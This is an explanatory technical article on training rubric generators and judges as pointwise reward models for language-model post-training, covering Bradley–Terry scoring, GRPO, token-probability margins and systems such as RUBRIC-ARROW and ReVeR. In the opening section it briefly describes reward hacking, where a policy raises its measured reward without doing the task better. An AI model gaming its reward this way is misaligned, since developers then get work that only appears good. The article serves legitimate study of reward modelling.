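# Jointly training a generator and a judge with reinforcement learning into a pointwise reward model

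## Reward models, rubrics and judges

A reward model is a machine-learning model that grades the output of another model, usually a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The grades serve as the reward for training that language model or as the basis for choosing among several responses. A pointwise reward model, or pointwise scorer, scores a response without seeing any competing response. Some pointwise scorers consist of two language models, a generator and a judge, trained together. The generator writes the grading criteria or, in some designs, the responses themselves, and the judge does the grading. Both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. The training is joint because each model's reward depends on the current version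 of the other.

### What a reward model is for

The policy is the model that writes the responses, and a rollout is one output sampled from a model in training. For some tasks, a short program can grade a rollout by comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known answer or by running code against tests. No comparable program exists for a short story or a piece of advice. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks non-verifiable, meaning that there is no ground truth to check a response against directly.

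People can still say which of two stories they prefer, but not fast enough to keep up with training. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a maths model on about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled answers to each, or about nine million answers in a single pass. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a model to them, and use that model to grade everything else.

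Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, which supplies the reward as a game supplies a score. But developers have to learn the reward model from preferences, so its rewards are approximate, and they are most accurate on responses like those in its training data. Training moves the policy away from those responses, and the policy may find ways to raise its measured reward without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this drift, developers usually train the policy to maximise its average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between itself and a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference policy.

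### From a single number to a rubric

The standard reward model rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the stronger item wins a comparison more often, though not always. The data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of a response, the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is

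$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response has a 50% probability of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so wrongly ordered pairs change the model more. In practice, developers take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. The finished model needs only one response at a time, so it is a pointwise scorer even though it learned from pairs.

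The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Pairwise labels therefore do not determine the absolute level of the scores, and a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 2.

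The score also comes without reasons. A developer who sees 1.7 cannot tell whether a factual error or a clumsy tone lowered the score, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single holistic score is often unreliable on open-ended tasks. A generative judge is a language model that writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. In the simplest version, a developer gives an existing model the question, the answers and grading instructions, without training it further. Under the grading prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark from 2023, the judge writes a short comparison of two answers and then chooses A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway such judges. Later researchers trained judges by reinforcement learning to reason at more length before deciding.

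A generative judge still chooses its own criteria case by case, whereas a rubric lists the criteria for one prompt in advance. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides these criteria into hard rules, which are explicit requirements of the prompt, and principles, which are general qualities such as clarity or sound reasoning. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user first describes war as armed conflict and suffering, then asks whether a *thumb war* is violent, and adds that they care about both physical and psychological violence. The rubric has two hard rules: the response must directly address thumb wars, and it must consider both kinds of violence. Its four principles cover clear definitions, balance, supporting reasons and a respectful tone. An eloquent essay on armed conflict may do well on all four principles but fails the first hard rule.

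Having experts write rubrics is slow and expensive. Prompting a leading commercial model to write them is faster, but each prompt adds to the cost, and the reward then depends on a model that the developer does not control. These drawbacks have led to interest in training a rubric generator, which reads the prompt $x$ and writes a rubric $R$, alongside a judge that applies it.

### One response at a time, or two

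The judge can be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise judge takes the prompt, the rubric and two responses, and picks the better response. A pointwise judge takes the prompt, the rubric and one response, and assesses whether, or how far, the response meets each criterion. A fixed formula then combines these verdicts into a score.

For $N$ candidate responses, the pointwise judge produces $N$ scores, while a pairwise judge may need up to $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons to cover every pair. That is 8 scores or 28 comparisons for 8 candidates, and 64 scores or 2,016 comparisons for 64. Xu and colleagues, who use a pairwise judge as a training reward, avoid comparing every pair by having the policy write one reference response and comparing every other rollout with it. They run each comparison once in each order and average the two verdicts, so the reward can only be 0, ½ or 1. Two rollouts that beat the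 reference in both orders therefore get the same reward, even if one is far better.

They run both orders because a pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. The same paper measures this effect by showing several judges the same pairs in one fixed order, in the reverse order and in a random mixture. On PPE-IFEval, a set of preference pairs about following precise instructions, a judge called RRM-7B had an accuracy of 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, which suggests that it strongly favors one position. In the mixture its accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as chance. RRM-7B was the extreme case. The accuracy of a version of another judge, RM-R1-7B, changed by 11.9 points on one benchmark and by less than a point on some others. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem, and judging each pair in both orders averages out some of what remains but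 doubles the computation.

A pointwise score does not depend on the order in which responses are presented. Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that it is a function of the prompt, the response and the rubric, so it stays the same regardless of the other candidates, whereas a pairwise judge assigns no value to a single response. Pointwise scores also put all candidates on one scale, which rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, a pairwise judge has the advantage of seeing both responses, so it can look for the detail that separates them. A pointwise judge must notice the same detail without knowing that it will matter, and its scores are often too coarse to reflect it. If two responses receive the same score, the pointwise judge cannot rank them.

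### The missing labels

The labels available in large numbers record which of two responses is better. A pointwise scorer has to grade each response alone, and a rubric-based one has to do so criterion by criterion. Jiang and colleagues treat this mismatch as the central obstacle, because a preference pair provides neither an absolute score for either response nor a verdict on any criterion.

A preference label only loosely constrains the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, each of which a response either meets or fails. There are 32 ways to mark one response and 1,024 ways to mark two. In 386 of these 1,024, the first response meets more criteria than the second, so all 386 are equally consistent with a label that prefers the first. Many of them contain plainly false verdicts. For example, the judge might wrongly mark the better response as concise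 but still rank the two responses correctly.

A Bradley–Terry model can learn from such labels by gradient descent because its loss compares two scores, each a smooth function of the model's weights. In a rubric-based scorer, the generator samples a rubric, then the judge samples an explanation and a verdict, and ordinary derivatives do not pass through sampled words. One solution is to get the missing labels from a stronger model and train the judge to imitate them. The other is reinforcement learning, which needs only a number at the end, such as 1 if the two scores are in the right order and 0 otherwise.

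### Four methods that use or train a scorer

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of the desired output, such as good rubrics or judgments, and trains the model to imitate them by making each token more probable given the tokens before it. The method is stable and teaches format quickly. But it cannot reward a rubric for leading to the right ranking, so joint training usually uses it as a short warm-up before reinforcement learning.

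The reinforcement learning method in most of this work is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced. For one prompt the model samples a group of $G$ rollouts, and each receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

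Suppose a policy writes four responses and a pointwise scorer gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the tokens of the first response more probable and those of the last less probable, while the middle two exert no push. In full, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

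where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the rollout under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. (Implementations usually apply the ratio token by token.) The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, and the last term is the penalty on drift again. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average in its place and saves the memory.

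Adding 0.3 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged. Preference pairs don't determine the absolute level of the scores, but GRPO doesn't use it, so the scorer only has to get the order and relative spacing right among responses to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, gives a gap of a few hundredths as much weight as a wide one, whether it reflects quality or noise. Scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 also yield +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division. This weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two rollouts succeed. In either version, four equal scores provide no training signal.

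During training, the rubric generator's rollouts are rubrics and the judge's are judgments, rather than responses to a user.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without sampling from it during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the solution to the drift-penalised objective lets the reward be written in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss directly on the policy, and minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A separate scorer can still be used to make the pairs beforehand, by grading several responses to a prompt and taking the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

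In best-of-$N$ selection, the policy generates $N$ responses, the scorer grades them, and the user gets the one with the highest score, all without changing any weights. As $N$ grows, the selected response is more likely to be one that the scorer overrates.

### Four systems

Four systems come up repeatedly below. Liu and colleagues released Rubric-RM in October 2025, and they fine-tuned its generator and pairwise judge separately. Xu and colleagues followed in February 2026 with Rubric-ARM, which also has a pairwise judge but trains the two parts jointly. In May 2026, Jiang and colleagues combined joint training with a pointwise judge in RUBRIC-ARROW. Liu and Wang published ReVeR in October 2026. It is also pointwise, but they trained its parts separately. Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang co-wrote all four papers, and Ran Xu and Tony Yu co-wrote the first three, so comparisons among these systems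 are seldom between independent teams.

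## How a rubric and a judge give one response a score

RUBRIC-ARROW's rubric generator and judge are two language models, each trained from the open eight-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B. The generator runs first and the judge second, and a fixed formula then combines the judge's verdicts into one score for the response.

### From prompt to weighted average

The generator writes the rubric as a numbered list. Each item begins with "The response" and is labeled either a hard rule or a principle. Jiang and colleagues run the generator at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt should therefore yield the same rubric, so developers can generate it once and use it for every candidate response.

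The judge handles the whole rubric in one pass, writing an explanation and then a true/false verdict for each criterion in turn. If a criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them to earn a "true". Because a language model writes from left to right, each verdict depends on the explanation just before it and on what the judge wrote about earlier criteria. The judge runs at temperature 1, so it samples words at random according to their probabilities, and a second pass over the same response can produce different explanations and a different score.

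Let $a_k$ be 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as true and 0 otherwise, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. Under a rubric of $K$ criteria, response $y$ to prompt $x$ gets the weighted average

$$s(x,y) = \frac{w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_K a_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K},$$

with a weight of 3 for each hard rule and 1 for each principle.

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how birding differs from bird watching. Response A calls birding the more active and committed pursuit. Response B claims that people do birding with their eyes and bird watching with their ears. RUBRIC-ARROW's generator wrote one hard rule, that the response must directly address the difference, and two principles about definitions and primary distinctions. The judge found that A met only the hard rule and B met none of the three criteria, so A scored 3/5 and B scored 0.

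RIFL, another rubric-based scorer, was also tested on this pair. Its generator wrote one hard rule and seven principles, including organisation, concision and neutral tone. The judge marked B as inaccurate, but also as organised, concise and neutral. B met four criteria and A met two, so B scored higher even though it was wrong. A weighted average doesn't prevent this, because each stylistic principle in a long rubric counts as much as the principle about accuracy.

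Despite the extra weight on hard rules, a response that breaks one can still outscore a response that meets them all. The thumb-war rubric from the previous section has two hard rules and four principles, so its weights add up to ten. An essay that covers both kinds of violence and meets all four principles, but never mentions thumb wars, scores 7/10. A blunt reply that meets both hard rules and none of the principles scores 6/10. In general, three principles cancel one hard rule and four outweigh it. RUBRIC-ARROW reports two ablation experiments (tests that remove or replace one component), but neither tries other weights.

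### Why true/false verdicts tie

With two hard rules and two principles, the judge can mark a response in 16 ways, but the score can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8. With four principles instead of two, the judge can mark a response in 64 ways, and the score can take 11 values.

Many good responses also tie at the maximum score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PointRubric, a dataset whose rubrics each have two hard and four soft criteria, again with weights of 3 and 1. For each of 1,042 prompts, a small commercial model wrote one answer without seeing the rubric, and the larger model GPT-4o graded it. 486 answers met every criterion. If a policy writes two such answers to the same prompt, even a perfectly accurate judge cannot rank them with this formula.

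Ties are common in RUBRIC-ARROW as well. When Jiang and colleagues used true/false verdicts, 140 of 488 pairs (29%) from the InfoBench benchmark tied, as did 115 of 444 (26%) from IFBench.

### The probability behind the verdict

Before the judge writes "true" or "false", it computes a probability for every possible next token. The weighted average above uses only the word the judge samples. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes/no verdict as a one-bit degradation of those probabilities, which discards most of their information about ranking.

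RUBRIC-ARROW keeps the probabilities. For each criterion it takes the margin

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false" at the position of the verdict. It then puts $d_k$ in place of $a_k$ in the weighted average. A margin of 0.90 means roughly 95% for "true" and 5% for "false", and a margin of −0.40 means roughly 30% and 70%. The score now runs from −1 to 1. If the two probabilities add up to 1, then $d_k = 2p_k^{\text{true}} - 1$, and the ranking is the same as it would be under the weighted average of the probabilities of "true".

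Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian recipe with at most six ingredients. The rubric has two hard rules and two principles, and the judge marks both response A and response B as meeting all of these except the last principle. Response B lists seven ingredients, or six if "salt and pepper" counts as one.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on both | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian (hard rule) | 3 | true | 0.98 | 0.96 |
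| Has at most six ingredients (hard rule) | 3 | true | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Gives clear steps (principle) | 1 | true | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Suggests substitutions (principle) | 1 | false | −0.40 | −0.80 |

With true/false verdicts, both responses score $(3+3+1)/8 = 7/8$. With margins, the scores are

$$s_A = \frac{3(0.98) + 3(0.90) + 0.60 - 0.40}{8} = 0.73, \qquad s_B = \frac{3(0.96) + 3(0.40) + 0.70 - 0.80}{8} \approx 0.50.$$

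Most of the gap comes from the ingredient limit, because the judge is less confident that B meets it and the weight of 3 increases the effect of that difference on the score.

The margin measures how sure the judge is that a response meets a criterion, not how well the response meets it. A recipe with three ingredients and one with exactly six both comply with the limit, but the shorter list is easier to check and may get the higher margin. A judge can also be confident in a verdict that ignores some of the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three language-model judges checked factual claims against evidence. Their confidence was well calibrated overall, but the thresholds the researchers tried could not separate correct verdicts from those that ignored one side of mixed evidence.

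Margins can also reverse the ranking of two responses that weren't tied under true/false verdicts. A third recipe that passes all four criteria with margins of 0.30 would get a perfect score under true/false verdicts, but with margins it scores 0.30 and ranks below both A and B.

### Do the margins break ties correctly?

Jiang and colleagues tested this on the pairs from InfoBench and IFBench, two instruction-following benchmarks. They compared margins with true/false verdicts, and replaced the judge's probabilities with random ones as a control.

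On InfoBench, the margins ranked 98 of the 140 tied pairs correctly, against 63 for the random control. On IFBench, the margins ranked 68 of 115 correctly, against 67 for the control. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from meaningful confidence rather than arbitrary tie-breaking. The InfoBench result supports this conclusion, since random guessing would almost never get 98 of 140 right. The IFBench result supports it only weakly. Random guessing would get 57 or 58 of 115 right on average and would reach 68 about 3% of the time, so the random control was lucky, and the margins probably contain a little information about these ties.

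Jiang and colleagues also point out that the margins preserved most of the predictions that were already correct (305 of 312 on InfoBench and 234 of 255 on IFBench), while the random control preserved only 160 and 130. But their control assigned random scores to every pair, tied or not, so it was bound to ruin about half of the correct predictions. A fairer control would leave the untied pairs alone and toss a coin for the rest. Its expected accuracy is the same as the accuracy of true/false verdicts with each tie worth half a point, so the published counts are enough to work it out:

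| Scoring method | InfoBench (488 pairs) | IFBench (444 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| True/false verdicts, ties count as errors | 63.9% | 57.4% |
| True/false verdicts, ties count as half | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Margins for every pair | 83.6% | 70.9% |
| Margins for tied pairs only | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| Random scores for every pair | 48.2% | 52.9% |

Breaking ties with the margins instead of a coin toss adds 5.3 points on InfoBench and about half a point on IFBench. If ties counted as errors, the margins would appear to add 13.5 points on IFBench, but a coin toss would add 13 points by itself.

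IFBench gained so little because the margins also changed predictions for pairs that had not tied. Among those pairs, the margins corrected 13 of 74 wrong predictions but reversed 21 of 255 correct ones. This net loss of eight pairs cancelled most of the gain from breaking ties. Using the true/false verdicts first and the margins only to break ties would have improved results by 1.8 points on IFBench and 0.4 on InfoBench.

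### Soft scores from other judges

Xie and colleagues compared several ways of getting a verdict from the same model, using Qwen3 models of four sizes and one criterion at a time. In the simplest, the model writes 1 or 0. In another, it writes nothing, and the researchers compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}), \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

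They also trained probes, which are small linear classifiers that read the model's internal state at the last token and predict whether the response meets the criterion. The language model stays frozen. The figures below show how often each method agreed with GPT-4o's labels on PointRubric, with hard criteria counting three times as much as soft ones.

| Model size | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
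|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.0% | 58.2% | 80.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.8% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| 4 billion | 79.0% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 88.8% | 90.7% | 91.4% |

For the smaller models, the probabilities are far more accurate than the written verdicts. Formatting may explain some of that gap, because answers that the researchers' software could not parse counted as invalid. At eight billion parameters, the size of RUBRIC-ARROW's judge, the advantage shrinks to two points on PointRubric but is much larger on a set of science questions. Fine-tuning can reverse the order. After Xie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write verdicts, its written verdicts reached 90.2% on PointRubric, compared with 71.3% for its Yes/No probabilities. These figures measure accuracy after rounding to yes or no, so they do not show how well the unrounded scores rank two responses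 that meet the same criteria.

RUBRIC-ARROW also differs in that its judge writes an explanation before each verdict. In the birding example, the judge wrote that Response B "lacks clear definitions for each term" and then marked the criterion as false. After such a sentence, "true" would be very unlikely, so the margin would be close to −1 even if the judge could easily have written a more favourable explanation. Much of the judge's uncertainty may therefore lie in which explanation it samples, which the probabilities at the verdict token do not capture. Averaging the scores of several passes would capture some of this uncertainty but would take more computation.

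A judge could also give its verdict before its explanation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both orders and verdicts with no explanation, then used the true/false verdicts to train small policies on medical and scientific questions. Giving the verdict first led to the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, and explaining first did so in three. They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then follow it. They did not use token probabilities, so it is unclear whether giving the verdict first would improve RUBRIC-ARROW's margins.

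Probabilities can also be too extreme to separate responses. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that in a sample of yes-or-no judgments by models that check evidence, the losing answer had a median probability of about $10^{-10}$. The paper recommends the log-odds ($\Delta$ above), which rank single verdicts in the same order but keep near-ties apart. RUBRIC-ARROW's margin equals $\tanh(\Delta/2)$ when the two probabilities add up to 1. It is 0.76 at $\Delta = 2$, 0.96 at $\Delta = 4$ and 0.9999 at $\Delta = 10$, so further confidence beyond that point hardly changes the score. However, if log-odds were averaged over a rubric, one extremely confident verdict could outweigh several moderate ones.

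Xie and colleagues ran into saturation. Their 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced 287 exact ties on PointRubric. They also used an 8-billion-parameter probe to grade a policy in training. In each of the eight groups they inspected, it gave all four responses a reward above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. The resulting policy scored 0.506 on held-out science questions, against 0.643 for a policy trained with the smaller probe, even though the larger probe had been slightly more accurate on fixed responses. Eight groups are a small sample, but they show that continuous scores can be so close together that they distinguish responses little better than ties do.

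### Hard rules first, then graded principles

ReVeR, the pointwise scorer by Liu and Wang, does not use token probabilities. Its judge gives each hard rule a 0 or a 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its marks on the principles average $m$, the score is

$$S = h + \frac{m}{101}.$$

The average mark is at most 100, so the second term is at most 100/101. Since this is less than 1, high marks on the principles can't make up for a broken hard rule. Responses rank first by the number of hard rules they meet, and the principles only decide between responses that meet the same number. In the thumb-war example, the essay that ignores thumb wars scores at most 1.99 under this formula, and the blunt reply scores at least 2.00.

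Liu and Wang illustrate the formula with a user who wants a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. The rubric has four hard rules and one principle. Neither response names a college, so both fail the first hard rule. ReVeR's judge, which can run short Python programs, counted 16 p's in Response A and 13 in Response B. A therefore meets three hard rules, while B meets two. A gets 10 out of 100 on the principle, for a score of $3 + 10/101 = 3.10$. B gets 0 on the principle, for a score of 2.00.

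The maximum of $S$ here is 4.99, but it changes with the number of hard rules, so a 3.10 on one prompt is not comparable with a 3.10 on another. When Liu and Wang need a common scale, they divide $S$ by its maximum for that rubric, which turns the two scores into 0.62 and 0.40.

For the vegetarian recipes, once the judge had passed both responses on the ingredient limit, the doubt about salt and pepper would not affect their ReVeR scores, which would differ only by their marks on the principles. If A received marks of 80 and 30 and B received 85 and 10, A would score 2.54 and B would score 2.47. This method avoids penalising a response just because its compliance is hard to verify, but a wrong verdict on a hard rule changes the score by a full point, however unsure the judge was.

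The judge's instructions describe what marks of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 mean and discourage rounding to multiples of five or ten. The judge used more than 90 different values. Marks of 80 or higher made up 47% of the marks on preferred responses and 28% of those on rejected responses.

These marks remove most ties, but they are weak evidence about which response is better. Across Liu and Wang's benchmarks, 41–42% of pairs tied on hard rules, and in those pairs the principles favoured the preferred response only 58–59% of the time. On 123 instruction-following prompts from RubricBench, the version of ReVeR trained by imitation alone was right in 75.8% of the pairs decided by hard rules and 43.4% of the pairs decided by principles. Principles decided only about 43 pairs per run, too few to show that their accuracy was below chance. Only 4.1% of the pairs ended in a tie.

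Zhang and colleagues tested graded marks more directly, by comparing a judge's ratings of each criterion from 0 to 10 with its true-or-false marks. The ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. They led to a better policy in seven of eight comparisons with a judge of 20 billion parameters, but in only three of eight with a judge of 3 billion. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The larger judge's verdicts agreed less often with the reference labels when it gave ratings, so any benefit to the policy came from finer distinctions or steadier marks rather than from more accurate verdicts.

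## Training the judge on preference pairs

Jiang and colleagues use pairwise labels to compute the reward for RUBRIC-ARROW's pointwise judge. The judge reads a single response, and the competing response affects only how much reward each grading earns.

### A reward for every grading

The rubric generator stays frozen while the judge trains, so Jiang and colleagues generate the rubric for each training prompt once and reuse it throughout this phase. The judge applies the same rubric to both responses.

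Call the preferred response $y^+$ and the other response $y^-$. The judge grades each of them $n$ times, and the scores vary because it samples its words. Each score is the weighted average of margins from the previous section. Let $s_m^+$ and $s_m^-$ be the scores from the $m$-th grading of each response, and let $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ be the averages over all $n$ gradings. Each grading is then compared with the average of the *other* response:

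$$R_m^+ = \mathbb{1}\big[s_m^+ > \bar s^-\big], \qquad R_m^- = \mathbb{1}\big[s_m^- < \bar s^+\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A grading of the preferred response therefore earns 1 if it beats the other response's average, and a grading of the other response earns 1 if it falls below the preferred response's average. The judge phase maximises the mean of these $2n$ rewards over the training pairs:

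$$J_{\text{judge}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(R_m^+ + R_m^-\big)\right].$$

Suppose $n = 2$. The preferred response scores 0.6 and 0.2, for an average of 0.4, and the other response scores 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.3.

| Response | Score | Average of the other response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | +1 |
| Preferred | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
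| Other | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | +1 |

GRPO treats all $2n$ gradings as one group. The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update makes the judge more likely to write the gradings that gave the preferred response 0.6 and the other response 0.1, and less likely to write the ones that gave them 0.2 and 0.5.

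The judge's input doesn't indicate which response is preferred, so the judge can increase its reward only by basing its grades on features of the response itself. This means it can still grade single responses after training, when there are no pairs.

The published settings list six generations for the judge. If six is the number per response, then $n = 6$ and each group has 12 rewards. If six is the size of the whole group, then $n = 3$.

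### An earlier pointwise judge trained on pairs

A year earlier, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) had success with a simpler reward in *J1*. They trained a judge to read one response, reason about it and give it a score from 0 to 10, without a separate rubric. The judge scored the two responses in each preference pair separately and received a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher. The 22,000 training pairs were synthetic. For chat prompts, the worse response answered a distorted version of the prompt, and for maths problems it reached the wrong answer.

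Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pairwise judge on the same data. On PPE Correctness, a set of pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers, the eight-billion-parameter pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. The pairwise judge was right on 59.2% of pairs in one order and 58.4% in the other, but on only 39.1% in both orders. They compare 53.8% with 39.1% and conclude that the pointwise judge is better by this stricter standard, but the standard is much harder on the pairwise judge, which has to be right twice. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge's average over the two orders. At 70 billion parameters, the corresponding figures are about 72% and 73%. Scoring each response separately therefore lost little accuracy, although it left smaller gaps between the two responses' scores.

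With one comparison per grading, however, the reward depends on which opposing grading it is randomly paired with. In the example above, comparing 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.2 with 0.1 gives all four gradings a reward of 1, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. Comparing 0.6 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.5 gives 0.6 and 0.1 a reward of 1, and 0.2 and 0.5 a reward of 0. RUBRIC-ARROW avoids this randomness by comparing each grading with the average of the opposing gradings. This adds no computation because GRPO needs several gradings anyway.

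### When the reward favours the right order

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward. They treat the score from one grading as a fixed level plus random noise, $S^+ = \mu^+ + \xi^+$ for the preferred response and $S^- = \mu^- + \xi^-$ for the other, and call the true gap $\Delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. The expected reward on the pair is

$$J_n = \tfrac12 P\big(S^+ > \bar S_n^-\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(\bar S_n^+ > S^-\big),$$

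where the bars mark averages over $n$ gradings.

The preference-consistency theorem assumes that the noise is independent from one grading to the next, continuous, symmetric and zero on average. Under those conditions, $J_n$ is above ½ if and only if $\Delta > 0$, and exactly ½ if $\Delta = 0$, so the judge does better than a coin toss on this reward only if its scores put the pair in the right order on average. In the proof, the difference $S^+ - \bar S_n^-$ equals $\Delta$ plus a noise term that is positive half the time, so a positive $\Delta$ makes the difference positive more than half the time. The same argument covers the other comparison.

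Scores built from true/false verdicts are not continuous, and the theorem can fail for them. Suppose a rubric has one criterion, and the judge marks the preferred response as meeting it 90% of the time and the other response 80% of the time. In a single comparison, the preferred response wins only if it passes and the other fails, which happens 18% of the time. Most comparisons are ties, and a tie earns 0 for both gradings. Averaging raises the expected reward, but with $n = 6$ it is only 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, even though the judge gives the preferred response the higher expected score. The expected reward approaches 0.55 as $n$ grows.

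Margins make exact ties rare, but the noise in the scores can still be asymmetric. No score can exceed 1, so a response that usually scores near 1 can fall further than it can rise. Suppose the judge always gives the preferred response about 0.8, and gives the other response about 0.9 in 70% of gradings and about 0.3 in the rest. The preferred response has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.72, but wins only 30% of single comparisons.

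These failures distort the reward as a measure of the judge's quality, but they do not make it push scores in the direction opposite to the label. Within a group, every grading of the preferred response is compared with the same threshold, so a higher score never earns less reward than a lower one. For the other response, a lower score never earns less than a higher one.

### How much the averaging helps

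The theorem on variance reduction adds the assumption that the noise follows a normal distribution. If both responses have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A single comparison ($n = 1$) includes the noise of two gradings. As $n$ grows, the noise in the opposite average disappears and only the noise of the grading itself remains.

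| True gap | $n = 1$ | $n = 3$ | $n = 6$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| One standard deviation | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Two standard deviations | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

For a gap of half a standard deviation, the possible improvement is only five points, and six gradings achieve about three quarters of it. The gain is split less evenly between the two responses when one is harder to grade. If that response's noise is three times as large and the gap equals the smaller standard deviation, agreement rises from 0.62 to 0.68 with $n = 6$. Nearly all of this increase comes from the less noisy response, because its gradings are no longer compared with just a single noisy grading.

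Neither of RUBRIC-ARROW's ablations replaces the averages with single comparisons, so the size of the benefit in actual training remains unknown.

### What the order of two scores leaves open

Multiplying every score on a prompt by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the rewards, because the averages change in the same way. The reward therefore determines neither the size of the gaps between scores nor their general level. Bradley–Terry training also leaves the level undetermined, but under it each gap corresponds to a predicted probability of preference.

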